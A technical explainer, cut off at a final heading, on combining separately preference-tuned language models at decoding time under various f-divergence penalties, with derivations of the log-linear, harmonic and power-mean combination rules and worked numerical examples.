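# Combining Aligned Language Models at Decoding Time under f-Divergences Other than Reverse KL

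## What is being combined, and what does the regularizer do?

Multi-objective decoding combines several language models to write one text. Each model was trained separately for one objective, such as helpfulness, safety or coding, and the user decides how much each objective counts. As the text is written, a formula merges the models' probabilities into one set, so the user can change the balance immediately by adjusting the weights, with no further training. The right formula depends on how the models were trained, and in particular on the penalty that kept each one from drifting too far from its starting point. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the method (MOD for short) and derived formulas for a family of penalties called f-divergences. The usual penalty, reverse KL, belongs to that family and leads to the simplest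 formula.

### Policies, rewards and the reference policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens at each step (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model is therefore a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution π over responses y to a prompt x. Most of the mathematics concerns one fixed prompt, so the notation can usually omit x. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over.

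A *reward* R(y) is a number that measures how good a response y is by some standard. Usually, annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns scores that fit their choices. The common assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Since this probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The derivation below uses this fact.

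A policy that maximizes only expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it is optimal even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. Real rewards are also imperfect. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy that moves far enough from that text will produce bad responses that score well, which is called over-optimization.

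Developers therefore tune against a compromise. They fix a *reference policy* π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised training on example answers and before any preference tuning, and look for the π that maximizes

E_π[R(y)] − β D(π, π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, D measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on D. In the standard version, training subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled response, and the average of that log-ratio over the policy's samples is the reverse KL divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) adds that the penalty should also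 limit language drift and the forgetting of earlier skills, and describes reverse KL as the common choice.

As β goes to 0, the collapse returns, and with a very large β the policy hardly changes. The penalty has drawbacks at intermediate values too. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that a KL penalty protects diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it can limit a model's improvement when the starting point is weak.

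### The task

Now suppose there are M rewards R_1, …, R_M, and for each a *single-objective policy* π_i that maximizes E_π[R_i(y)] − β D(π, π_ref), all with the same π_ref, β and D. A user supplies weights w_1, …, w_M, non-negative and summing to 1. The task is to find the policy π_w that maximizes

E_π[Σ_i w_i R_i(y)] − β D(π, π_ref)

from π_ref and the π_i alone. Nobody may consult the rewards, and nobody may train anything.

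Both restrictions have practical reasons. Someone who downloads a tuned model often gets no reward model with it, and in some cases none exists, because direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy directly from the comparisons. On retraining, Shi and colleagues observe that there are usually fewer than five objectives but no limit to how users can weight them. Even a coarse grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weightings for two objectives and 66 for three, and a method that retrains for each weighting needs that many runs. Combination needs only two or three trained models, but it has to keep all of them in memory while generating text.

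The task is to maximize a sum of unknown reward functions, which is possible because each reward can be recovered from a policy tuned to the optimum for it. Comparing that policy's probabilities with those of π_ref shows what the reward favored and by how much. The method for recovering the reward from this comparison depends on D.

### f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two policies through the *ratio* u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The ratio is 1 where tuning left a response alone and 3 where tuning made it three times as likely. Take a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0, the *generator*, and define

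D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The average of u under π_ref is always 1, because the sum of π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) is the sum of π(y). Because f is convex, D_f is therefore never below f(1) = 0. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, also require f to be strictly convex around 1, so that D_f is zero only when the two policies are identical.

With f(u) = u log u, the definition becomes Σ π log(π/π_ref), which is KL(π‖π_ref), the *reverse KL*. With f(u) = −log u, it becomes KL(π_ref‖π), the *forward KL*. The derivative f′ matters as much as f here because it connects a policy to its reward.

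| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Derivative f′(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) |
| Alpha (0 < α < 1) | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α |
| Jeffreys | u log u − log u | log u + 1 − 1/u |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −1/2 for u < 1, 1/2 for u > 1 |

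The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two KL divergences. The alpha row follows Wang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues print its denominator as α(1 − α), which reverses the sign and makes f concave, so it would no longer define a divergence. The derivative they list beside it is correct, so the denominator looks like a misprint.

Two generators that differ by a multiple of u − 1 define the same divergence, because u − 1 averages to zero under π_ref. The derivative of the alpha family's generator tends to log u as α goes to 0 and equals 1 − 1/u at α = 1. These differ from the derivatives in the reverse and forward KL rows, respectively, only by a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

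The same freedom lets us compare the penalties by adding to each the multiple of u − 1 that makes its curve flat at u = 1. Per unit of reference probability, the penalty for a response that tuning made a hundred times likelier is then about 362 under reverse KL, about 94 under forward KL and 9,801 under chi-squared. For a response made a hundred times less likely, the penalties are about 0.94, 3.6 and 0.98. When the policy lowers a response's probability, the reverse KL penalty never exceeds 1, however far the probability falls, whereas the forward KL penalty grows without limit. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which forward KL penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, and reverse KL discourages text that the reference finds unlikely.

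### The log-linear rule

Under reverse KL the whole problem takes a few lines. Start with one reward R and define

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the *normalizing constant*, is the one number for this prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in log π_ref cancel:

E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p).

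The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = p, so p is the unique best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with π_ref as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence.

Each single-objective policy is therefore an optimum of this form, and its reward is

R_i(y) = β log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_i.

Nobody knows Z_i, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by such a per-prompt amount have the same optimal policy, so the Z_i can go. The weighted reward is then, up to a constant, β Σ_i w_i log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)). Feed it back into the formula for p:

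π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · Π_i (π_i(y)/π_ref(y))^(w_i) = Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

Because the weights sum to 1, the factors of π_ref in the denominator multiply to a single π_ref, which cancels the one in front. The result is the *log-linear rule*, which adds up the models' log-probabilities, each multiplied by its weight, and renormalizes. The reference policy does not have to be run.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, equally likely under π_ref. The first policy gives them probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the second gives 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. With equal weights, the products are √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.16 for C, which renormalize to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Response B is now more likely than under either policy. This follows from the rewards. Under the first objective, B scores 0.69β below A and 2.08β above C, and under the second,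 A and C swap places. On average, B scores 0.69β, or β log 2, above both A and C, which makes it twice as likely as either.

The derivation assumes that every π_i is the exact optimum for its reward and that all of them used the same β. The second assumption is easy to relax. If policy i had its own β_i, its exponent becomes w_i β_i/β, and π_ref is included with the exponent that makes them all sum to 1. The rule also applies to whole responses, although in practice decoders apply it token by token. It remains a common starting point. For example, *MATO* (2026), a method for personalizing output at decoding time, begins with a weighted product of this kind but conditions one base model on each objective in turn instead of using separately tuned models.

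### Why anyone tunes with another divergence

The most common complaint about reverse KL is that it reduces variety. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its *mode-seeking* character, meaning that it tends to concentrate the policy on a few kinds of response, and they cite earlier findings that models tuned this way express a narrow range of political views. Forward KL is *mass-covering*. Its penalty grows without limit as the policy abandons a response the reference could give, which pushes the policy to keep some probability on all such responses. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) makes the same case for forward KL and Jensen-Shannon in training on problems with checkable answers, and compares forward KL to an "anchor dataset" that keeps the model rehearsing what it already knew.

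GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the mode-seeking account does not carry over reliably to a penalty added to a reward. They argue that how many kinds of response remain after tuning depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. The formula for p supports this in the reverse KL case. Tuning multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. For a difference of 1, that is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under π_ref. Someone who wants more variety might do well to try a larger β before a different f.

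Calibration is another motive. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and OpenAI has reported that preference tuning made GPT-4 less calibrated. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in calibration error between two policies is bounded by a function of the f-divergence between them, and that this bound goes to zero as the divergence does. The result seems to support staying close to a well-calibrated reference more than it supports choosing any particular divergence.

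Over-optimization gives a reason to penalize large ratios more heavily than reverse KL does. If the policy has made a response a hundred times likelier, the reference model seldom produced it, so the reward model had little data to learn from. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) therefore proposes chi-squared regularization. The chi-squared divergence is never smaller than the reverse KL, and it matches the rate at which errors in an estimated reward grow as the policy moves away from π_ref. However, its derivative stays finite as u falls to 0, so an optimal policy can give a response probability zero. This is a drawback when combining models, though not when tuning a single one, because the response's probability no longer shows how low its reward was.

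## How does the Legendre transform give the optimal combination for any f-divergence?

Under reverse KL, a logarithm turned each single-objective policy back into its reward, and an exponential turned the weighted reward into a combined policy. For another f-divergence, f′ replaces the logarithm and its inverse, (f′)^(−1), replaces the exponential. The Legendre transform gives this inverse and is also used to prove that the resulting policy is optimal. The argument requires f to be differentiable and strictly convex, and f′(u) to fall to minus infinity as u falls to 0. This last requirement, the barrier condition, ensures that no response ends up with probability zero. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, Jeffreys and the alpha family all meet these conditions.

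### The conjugate and the inverse of f′

The Legendre transform of f, or its *convex conjugate*, is

f*(s) = sup over u > 0 of (us − f(u)).

If s is the price per unit and f(u) is the cost of making u units, then f*(s) is the largest possible profit, and the u that achieves it is how many units to make. In the tuning problem, s is a response's reward minus a constant, and u is its ratio.

As u varies, us − f(u) has slope s − f′(u). It therefore peaks where f′(u) = s, which means at u = (f′)^(−1)(s). Differentiating f*(s) = us − f(u) at this u gives

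(f*)′(s) = u + (s − f′(u)) · du/ds = u,

because the bracket is zero at the peak. So the derivative of f* is the inverse of f′.

A numerical check with forward KL, where f(u) = −log u, confirms this. At s = −0.5, the quantity to maximize is −0.5u + log u, which peaks at u = 2 with the value −0.3069. The peak value is −0.3267 at s = −0.51 and −0.2867 at s = −0.49, so f* rises by 0.0400 over a step of 0.02. Its slope is therefore about 2.00, which matches the maximizer u = 2. The derivative f′(2) = −1/2 also matches the original s.

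The inverse is a simple expression for most of the common divergences. Jeffreys is an exception because its inverse involves the Lambert W function, which software has to evaluate numerically. *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a list of conjugates and their derivatives, but it uses "KL" for what this report calls reverse KL and "reverse KL" for forward KL.

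### From a reward to a policy and back

For one prompt and one reward, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(y), summing to 1, that maximize

Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Shi and colleagues solve it in a lemma that they credit to Wang and colleagues. They attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. Differentiating π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) brings out a factor 1/π_ref(y), which cancels the π_ref(y) in front, so the condition is

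R(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ = 0.

In other words, reward minus marginal penalty is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Dividing by β, writing Z for λ/β and inverting f′ gives the optimal policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)^(−1)(R(y)/β − Z).

(The printed proof sets Z = βλ, a slip that does not affect the formula.) The normalizing constant Z is now inside the bracket. Under reverse KL, where (f′)^(−1)(s) = e^(s−1), subtracting Z there is the same as dividing by e^Z, so Z is the logarithm of the earlier constant, apart from an added 1. With finitely many responses, exactly one Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, because raising Z pushes every ratio down towards 0 and lowering it makes at least one ratio arbitrarily large.

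A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. The conjugate shows that the candidate wins. For any policy π with ratios u(y), and any number Z,

E_π[R]/β − D_f(π‖π_ref) = Z + Σ_y π_ref(y) [u(y)(R(y)/β − Z) − f(u(y))] ≤ Z + Σ_y π_ref(y) f*(R(y)/β − Z).

The equality holds because the probabilities sum to 1, and the inequality follows from applying the definition of f* to each response. The two sides are equal only if every u(y) is the maximizer (f′)^(−1)(R(y)/β − Z). The policy with these ratios, using the Z that makes its probabilities sum to 1, is therefore the only one that reaches the bound. This Z is also the value that minimizes the right-hand side. Roulet and colleagues find the optimum through the same duality.

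Shi and colleagues state their lemma for generators that are strongly convex on all positive numbers, meaning that f″ stays above some positive number. Read literally, this condition excludes reverse KL, whose f″(u) = 1/u shrinks to 0 as u grows. But the proof uses only strict convexity, so the lemma holds for reverse KL too.

Solving the optimal policy for the reward gives the map in the other direction:

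R(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + βZ.

As under reverse KL, the policy determines its reward up to a per-prompt constant. No method can recover this constant from the policy, because adding it to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. Conversely, any policy that gives every response some probability is the exact optimum for the reward β f′(π/π_ref). The formula therefore returns a reward for any such model, whether or not training reached the optimum for the reward its developers intended.

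The reward also depends on which f the developers used. In the earlier example, the first policy's ratios for A, B and C are 1.92, 0.96 and 0.12. Under reverse KL, the reward gaps were 0.69β between A and B and 2.08β between B and C. Under forward KL, they were 0.52β and 7.29β. Forward KL heavily penalizes cutting a response to an eighth of its former probability, so C must have scored very badly to be cut that far.

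### The exact rule

Shi and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies both maps in turn. First, the reward of each single-objective policy is R_i(y) = β f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) + βZ_i. Second, the weighted reward Σ_i w_i R_i is itself a reward, so its best policy is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)^(−1)((1/β) Σ_i w_i R_i(y) − Z*),

where Z* is the constant for the weighted problem. Third, substituting the recovered rewards into the bracket cancels β and leaves Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)), plus Σ_i w_i Z_i, minus Z*. The last two terms do not depend on y, so a single constant Z = Z* − Σ_i w_i Z_i can replace them. The result is the *exact rule*:

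π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)^(−1)(Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) − Z).

Nobody needs to know Z* or any Z_i, because Z is simply the number that makes the left-hand side sum to 1.

Now add the example's second policy, the mirror image of the first, and suppose both come from tuning with forward KL. Then f′(u) = −1/u, and the calculation with equal weights is:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f′ of the first policy's ratio | −0.52 | −1.04 | −8.33 |
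| f′ of the second policy's ratio | −8.33 | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Average | −4.43 | −1.04 | −4.43 |
| Average minus Z, with Z = −0.64 | −3.79 | −0.40 | −3.79 |
| Combined ratio, after inverting f′ | 0.26 | 2.47 | 0.26 |
| Combined probability | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The log-linear rule gave B only 0.5, which was right for models tuned with reverse KL but is wrong for these. Here, that rule would achieve a little under half of the exact rule's improvement over π_ref on the forward KL objective.

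The derivation does not need the proposition's assumption that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If each policy i had its own penalty strength β_i, w_i β_i/β would replace w_i, as it did under reverse KL. The divergences can also differ. Each reward has to be recovered with the f that the developers used in tuning, but the last step can use any f the user wants for the combined policy. For example, a user could apply a Jensen-Shannon penalty when combining a model tuned with reverse KL and one tuned with forward KL.

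Comparing responses by weighted reward doesn't require Z. Shi and colleagues note in a further proposition that the difference in weighted reward between two responses is β times the difference in their values of Σ_i w_i f′(π_i/π_ref), so a user can rank responses by comparing these sums.

### The same operator in other work

Roulet and colleagues study a map from scores to probabilities that they call the *f-softargmax*. The ordinary softmax function, which they call softargmax, turns a list of scores θ into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing. The f-softargmax returns the distribution p that maximizes Σ_j p_j θ_j − D_f(p‖q) for a reference distribution q, and they use it in loss functions for training classifiers and language models. The exact rule is the f-softargmax with π_ref as q and the sums Σ_i w_i f′(π_i/π_ref) as the scores, so code for the f-softargmax can compute the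 exact rule when the options are few enough to list.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin et al., 2026) uses the f-softargmax for policies that act over many steps. The best regularized policy in each state is the f-softargmax of the actions' long-run values divided by the penalty strength. The paper's entry for Jensen-Shannon has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, so it matches half the generator the paper lists. Halving f has the same effect as halving β, so the factor would change a policy computed from rewards but not a combination of policies that all use the same f.

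In reinforcement learning from human feedback, Wu and colleagues derive the same optimal policy, again with the constant inside the bracket. Where (f′)^(−1) is steep, a small error in the estimated reward becomes a large error in probability, and their second algorithm samples responses from these steep regions more often when it collects new comparisons.

### A mean of the ratios

Leave Z aside for a moment. The exact rule transforms each ratio by f′, averages the results with the user's weights, and transforms back. Mathematicians call this a *quasi-arithmetic mean*. For a continuous, strictly monotonic function φ and positive weights that sum to 1, the mean of t_1, …, t_n is

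M_φ(t_1, …, t_n) = φ^(−1)(Σ_i w_i φ(t_i)).

This is the ordinary average when φ(t) = t, the geometric mean when φ(t) = log t, and the harmonic mean when φ(t) = 1/t. Like any mean, it lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers and equals their common value when they are all the same. The *constant-free rule*, which sets Z to zero, is π_ref(y) times the mean of the ratios π_i(y)/π_ref(y), with φ = f′. In the exact rule, Z shifts the average before f′ is inverted, so the result can fall outside the range of the individual ratios. For example, B has a ratio of 0.96 under both policies but 2.47 under the combined policy.

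According to *Means in money exchange operations* (2021), two functions φ and ψ produce the same mean for given weights exactly when ψ = aφ + b with a ≠ 0. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to the generator f therefore changes neither the mean nor the divergence. Multiplying f by a number also leaves the mean unchanged and only rescales β. Any other change to f gives a different mean for at least some ratios.

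### Why the rule is no longer log-linear

Under reverse KL, e^(s−Z−1) = e^(−Z) · e^(s−1), so Z multiplies every response by the same factor, which renormalizing removes. Under forward KL the inverse is −1/s, and −1/(s − Z) is not a fixed multiple of −1/s. For Z to factor out, (f′)^(−1)(s − Z) must equal (f′)^(−1)(s) times a number that depends only on Z. The only strictly increasing functions with this property are exponentials, whose inverses are logarithms, so f′(u) must be a log u + b, which is reverse KL up to scale. Roulet and colleagues likewise find a closed form for the f-softargmax over any number of options only under reverse KL, although several other divergences have one for two options.

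Under reverse KL, the odds of B against A depend only on the probabilities that the models assign to A and B, but under any other divergence they also depend on Z, and through Z on every other response to the prompt. In the forward KL example, the odds of B against A are 4.25 to 1 with Z set to zero and about 9.4 to 1 with the correct Z. f′(π_w/π_ref) is still the weighted average of the f′(π_i/π_ref) minus a constant, but this makes the rule linear in the log-probabilities only under reverse KL.

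### When the reference policy cancels

The log-linear rule doesn't need π_ref, which saves running one model. The constant-free rule for another divergence doesn't need it either if its mean is *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all the ratios π_i(y)/π_ref(y) by a number c multiplies their mean by c. The common factor 1/π_ref(y) then comes out of the mean and cancels the π_ref(y) in front, leaving the mean of the probabilities π_i(y). Conversely, if the result is the same whatever π_ref(y) is, the mean must be homogeneous.

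The only homogeneous quasi-arithmetic means of positive numbers are the power means, (Σ_i w_i t_i^p)^(1/p), with the geometric mean as the case p = 0. This classical theorem appears in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's *Inequalities*, and *On the homogenization of means* (2018) cites it as well known.

If the generator f has a continuous second derivative and its mean is homogeneous, then f′(cu) and f′(u), as functions of u, define the same mean, so f′(cu) = a f′(u) + b for some a and b that depend on c. Differentiating with respect to u gives c f″(cu) = a f″(u), and setting u = 1 gives a = c f″(c)/f″(1). Substituting for a gives f″(cu) f″(1) = f″(c) f″(u). The only continuous positive solutions are constant multiples of powers of u. Writing the power as u^(−1−α) gives the alpha family, in which α = 0 is reverse KL with the geometric mean and α = 1 is forward KL with the harmonic mean. The barrier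 condition rules out negative α, including chi-squared (α = −1), whose mean is the ordinary average.

Jensen-Shannon has f″(u) = 1/(u(1 + u)) and Jeffreys has f″(u) = 1/u + 1/u². Neither is a power of u, so the combined score depends on π_ref. Suppose two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. Under Jensen-Shannon, the constant-free score is 0.172 if π_ref gives the response a probability of 0.1, and 0.167 if π_ref gives it 0.05. In both cases, the score is 0.2 under reverse KL and 0.16 under forward KL. A decoder that combines models under a Jensen-Shannon penalty therefore has to run the reference policy as well.

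Power means also follow from requirements that don't involve a divergence. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that an equal-weight mean of positive numbers must be a power mean if it is homogeneous, strictly increasing, independent of the order of the numbers, and unchanged when each number in a group is replaced by the group's mean. Someone who thought these properties reasonable for averaging probabilities without a reference policy would therefore use a power mean.

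All of this assumes that the decoder drops Z. If the decoder keeps Z, the combination depends on π_ref again for every α above 0. Under forward KL, for instance, 1/π_w(y) equals Z/π_ref(y), which varies across responses, plus the weighted average of the 1/π_i(y).

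## What are the rules for forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and alpha-divergences?

Inverting f′ turns the exact rule into a computable formula. Shi and colleagues list the formulas for forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha family, but not for the Jeffreys divergence.

To keep the formulas short, write u_i for π_i(y)/π_ref(y), and s for Σ_i w_i f′(u_i) − Z. The combined policy is π_ref(y) times (f′)^(−1)(s), and Z = 0 gives the constant-free rule. The same example, with three responses and equal weights, will serve for every divergence:

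| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| π_1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| π_2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| u_1 | 1.4 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| u_2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Tuning pushed the first model towards A and the second towards C, and B's probability changed least. The log-linear rule, which is correct for reverse KL, gives 0.444, 0.291 and 0.265.

### Forward KL: a harmonic mean

Here f′(u) = −1/u, so setting s = −1/u gives u = −1/s. Since f′ takes only negative values, s has to be negative. Substituting s = −Σ_i w_i/u_i − Z gives the exact rule:

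π_w(y) = π_ref(y) / (Z + Σ_i w_i π_ref(y)/π_i(y)).

When Z = 0, π_ref(y) cancels, leaving the weighted harmonic mean 1/(Σ_i w_i/π_i(y)). This is 2/(1/0.7 + 1/0.2) = 0.311 for A, 0.240 for B and 0.167 for C.

For the exact rule, the sums Σ_i w_i/u_i are 1.607, 1.25 and 1.2. The probabilities add up to 1 when Z = −0.384, so the combined ratios are 1/1.223, 1/0.866 and 1/0.816. The combined probabilities are 0.409, 0.346 and 0.245, which makes B more likely than it is under either model or the reference.

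B gains so much because the same policies imply different rewards under the two divergences. Under reverse KL, C's weighted reward is 0.31β above B's, and B's is 0.09β above A's. Under forward KL, C's is only 0.05β above B's, and B's is 0.36β above A's. The first model halves C's probability, which implies a larger loss of reward under forward KL than under reverse KL, while the second model's boost to C implies a smaller gain.

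The harmonic mean can give negative scores when a weight is negative. Suppose a user sets the weights to 2 and −1, to move towards the first objective and away from the second. The constant-free rule then gives A a score of 1/(2/0.7 − 1/0.2) = −0.47, which cannot be a probability. The exact rule still gives valid probabilities of 0.879, 0.082 and 0.038, because Z rises to 1.64 and keeps every denominator positive. The log-linear rule avoids the problem because a product of powers is always positive.

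### Alpha-divergences: a power mean

For the alpha family, f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α. Setting this equal to s gives u^(−α) = 1 − αs, and therefore u = (1 − αs)^(−1/α), which requires s < 1/α. Because the weights sum to 1, substituting for s cancels the 1 and leaves

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · (αZ + Σ_i w_i (π_ref(y)/π_i(y))^α)^(−1/α).

With Z = 0, this becomes (Σ_i w_i π_i(y)^(−α))^(−1/α), the power mean with exponent −α.

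At α = 1/2, the generator is 2(1 − √u)², twice that of the Hellinger divergence. The constant-free scores in the example are 0.340, 0.242 and 0.191, and the exact probabilities are 0.431, 0.315 and 0.254. Each lies between the reverse KL and forward KL values.

Papers differ in which direction the α scale runs, so a value taken from another paper may need converting. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), for example, α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL. A model tuned at α = 0.3 on that scale needs the power mean with exponent −0.7, and using −0.3 would put the rule too close to the log-linear one. Only α = 1/2 is the same on both scales.

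### Jensen-Shannon: the reference policy stays

Here f′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)). Exponentiating s = log(2u/(1 + u)) and solving for u gives u = 1/(2e^(−s) − 1), for s below log 2. When the weights sum to 1, the factors of 2 cancel in the substitution, and the exact rule is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) / (e^Z · Π_i (1 + π_ref(y)/π_i(y))^(w_i) − 1).

The constant-free rule sets e^Z to 1. The remaining −1 prevents π_ref from cancelling.

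The formula is easier to read in terms of q_i = π_i(y)/(π_i(y) + π_ref(y)). If a coin toss decided whether model i or the reference wrote a response, q_i would be the probability that model i wrote it, given that the response is y. The constant-free rule takes the weighted geometric mean q of the q_i and converts it back to a ratio, q/(1 − q). For A, the two q_i are 0.583 and 0.286, their geometric mean is 0.408, and the ratio is 0.690. Multiplying by π_ref(A) = 0.5 gives a score of 0.345.

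The score always lies between the harmonic and geometric means of the models' probabilities. It approaches the geometric mean when π_ref(y) is much larger than every π_i(y), and the harmonic mean when π_ref(y) is much smaller.

### Jeffreys: the Lambert W function

Here f′(u) = log u + 1 − 1/u. To invert it, write v = 1/u. The equation s = 1 − v − log v rearranges to v + log v = 1 − s, and exponentiating gives v·e^v = e^(1−s). The Lambert W function solves equations of this form: W(t) is the number for which W(t)·e^(W(t)) = t. Therefore u = 1/W(e^(1−s)), and the exact rule is

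π_w(y) = π_ref(y) / W(exp(Z + Σ_i w_i (1/u_i − log u_i))).

*Optimal transport with f-divergence regularization and generalized Sinkhorn algorithm* (2021) gives the same inverse and recommends computing it with Newton's method. For numerical stability, it solves for W(e^(1−s)) directly instead of computing the exponential first. This matters in decoding because the exponent can be large. For example, it is about 500 for a response with a ratio of 1/1000 under an equally weighted model.

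*Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) derives the single-objective optimum for all the divergences in this section. The paper optimizes a probability distribution over statistical models instead of responses and minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward, but changing the sign of the loss gives the same formulas.

The full results for the example are:

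| Penalty used in tuning | Constant-free scores (A, B, C) | Z | Exact probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.374, 0.245, 0.224 | −0.171 | 0.444, 0.291, 0.265 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.345, 0.243, 0.191 | −0.132 | 0.436, 0.313, 0.251 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 0.340, 0.242, 0.191 | −0.272 | 0.431, 0.315, 0.254 |
| Jeffreys | 0.334, 0.242, 0.191 | −0.562 | 0.426, 0.317, 0.257 |
| Forward KL | 0.311, 0.240, 0.167 | −0.384 | 0.409, 0.346, 0.245 |

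Every row except reverse KL required a numerical search for Z. Under every penalty, A remains the most likely response even though C has the highest weighted reward, because the reference policy assigns A a probability of 0.5 and C only 0.2.

### The veto effect

The rules differ much more when one model gives a response a very low probability. Suppose two equally weighted models give it 0.001 and 0.5. The ordinary average is about 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.022, and the harmonic mean is 0.002. Forward KL uses the harmonic mean, so the first model's low probability in effect rules out the response.

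The harmonic mean can never exceed π_i(y)/w_i for any model i, because the sum Σ_j w_j/π_j(y) is at least as large as any one of its terms. This bound determines how strong each model's veto is. With two equally weighted models, the score is at most twice the lower probability, however high the other one is. For an alpha-divergence, the bound is π_i(y)/w_i^(1/α). In the same two-model case, this is four times the lower probability at α = 1/2 and 1,024 times at α = 0.1, which is too loose to restrain much. The log-linear rule has no bound of this kind.

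Under forward KL, a model with a small weight can still greatly reduce the combined score of a response. If the model that gives 0.001 has a weight of 0.01, the harmonic mean is only 0.083, while the geometric mean is 0.47, close to the other model's 0.5. A user who reduces an objective's weight to 1% may therefore expect it to stop mattering when it can still determine which responses remain likely.

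The veto also makes the score sensitive to errors in very small probabilities. With equal weights, a 1% error in the probability of 0.001 changes the harmonic mean by almost 1%, while a 1% error in the probability of 0.5 changes it by 0.002%. Under the geometric mean, either error changes the score by about 0.5%.

A low probability is evidence of a low reward only if tuning caused it. Suppose the prompt has only two possible responses, and the first model gives one of them a probability of 0.001. If the reference policy gave that response 0.3, tuning cut its probability by a factor of 300, and the exact forward KL rule gives it 0.002. If the reference policy also gave it 0.001, tuning left its probability unchanged, and the exact rule gives it 0.031. The harmonic mean is 0.002 in both cases because this constant-free rule ignores π_ref. The log-linear rule gives 0.031 in both cases, which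 is correct for models tuned with reverse KL.

Under Jensen-Shannon, the constant-free score for the same pair of probabilities is 0.014 if π_ref(y) is 0.3 and 0.0024 if it is 0.001. The score is lower in the second case even though the rewards are higher. A ratio of 500 adds little to the score because f′(u) cannot exceed log 2.

### Why a penalty known for spreading probability leads to a veto

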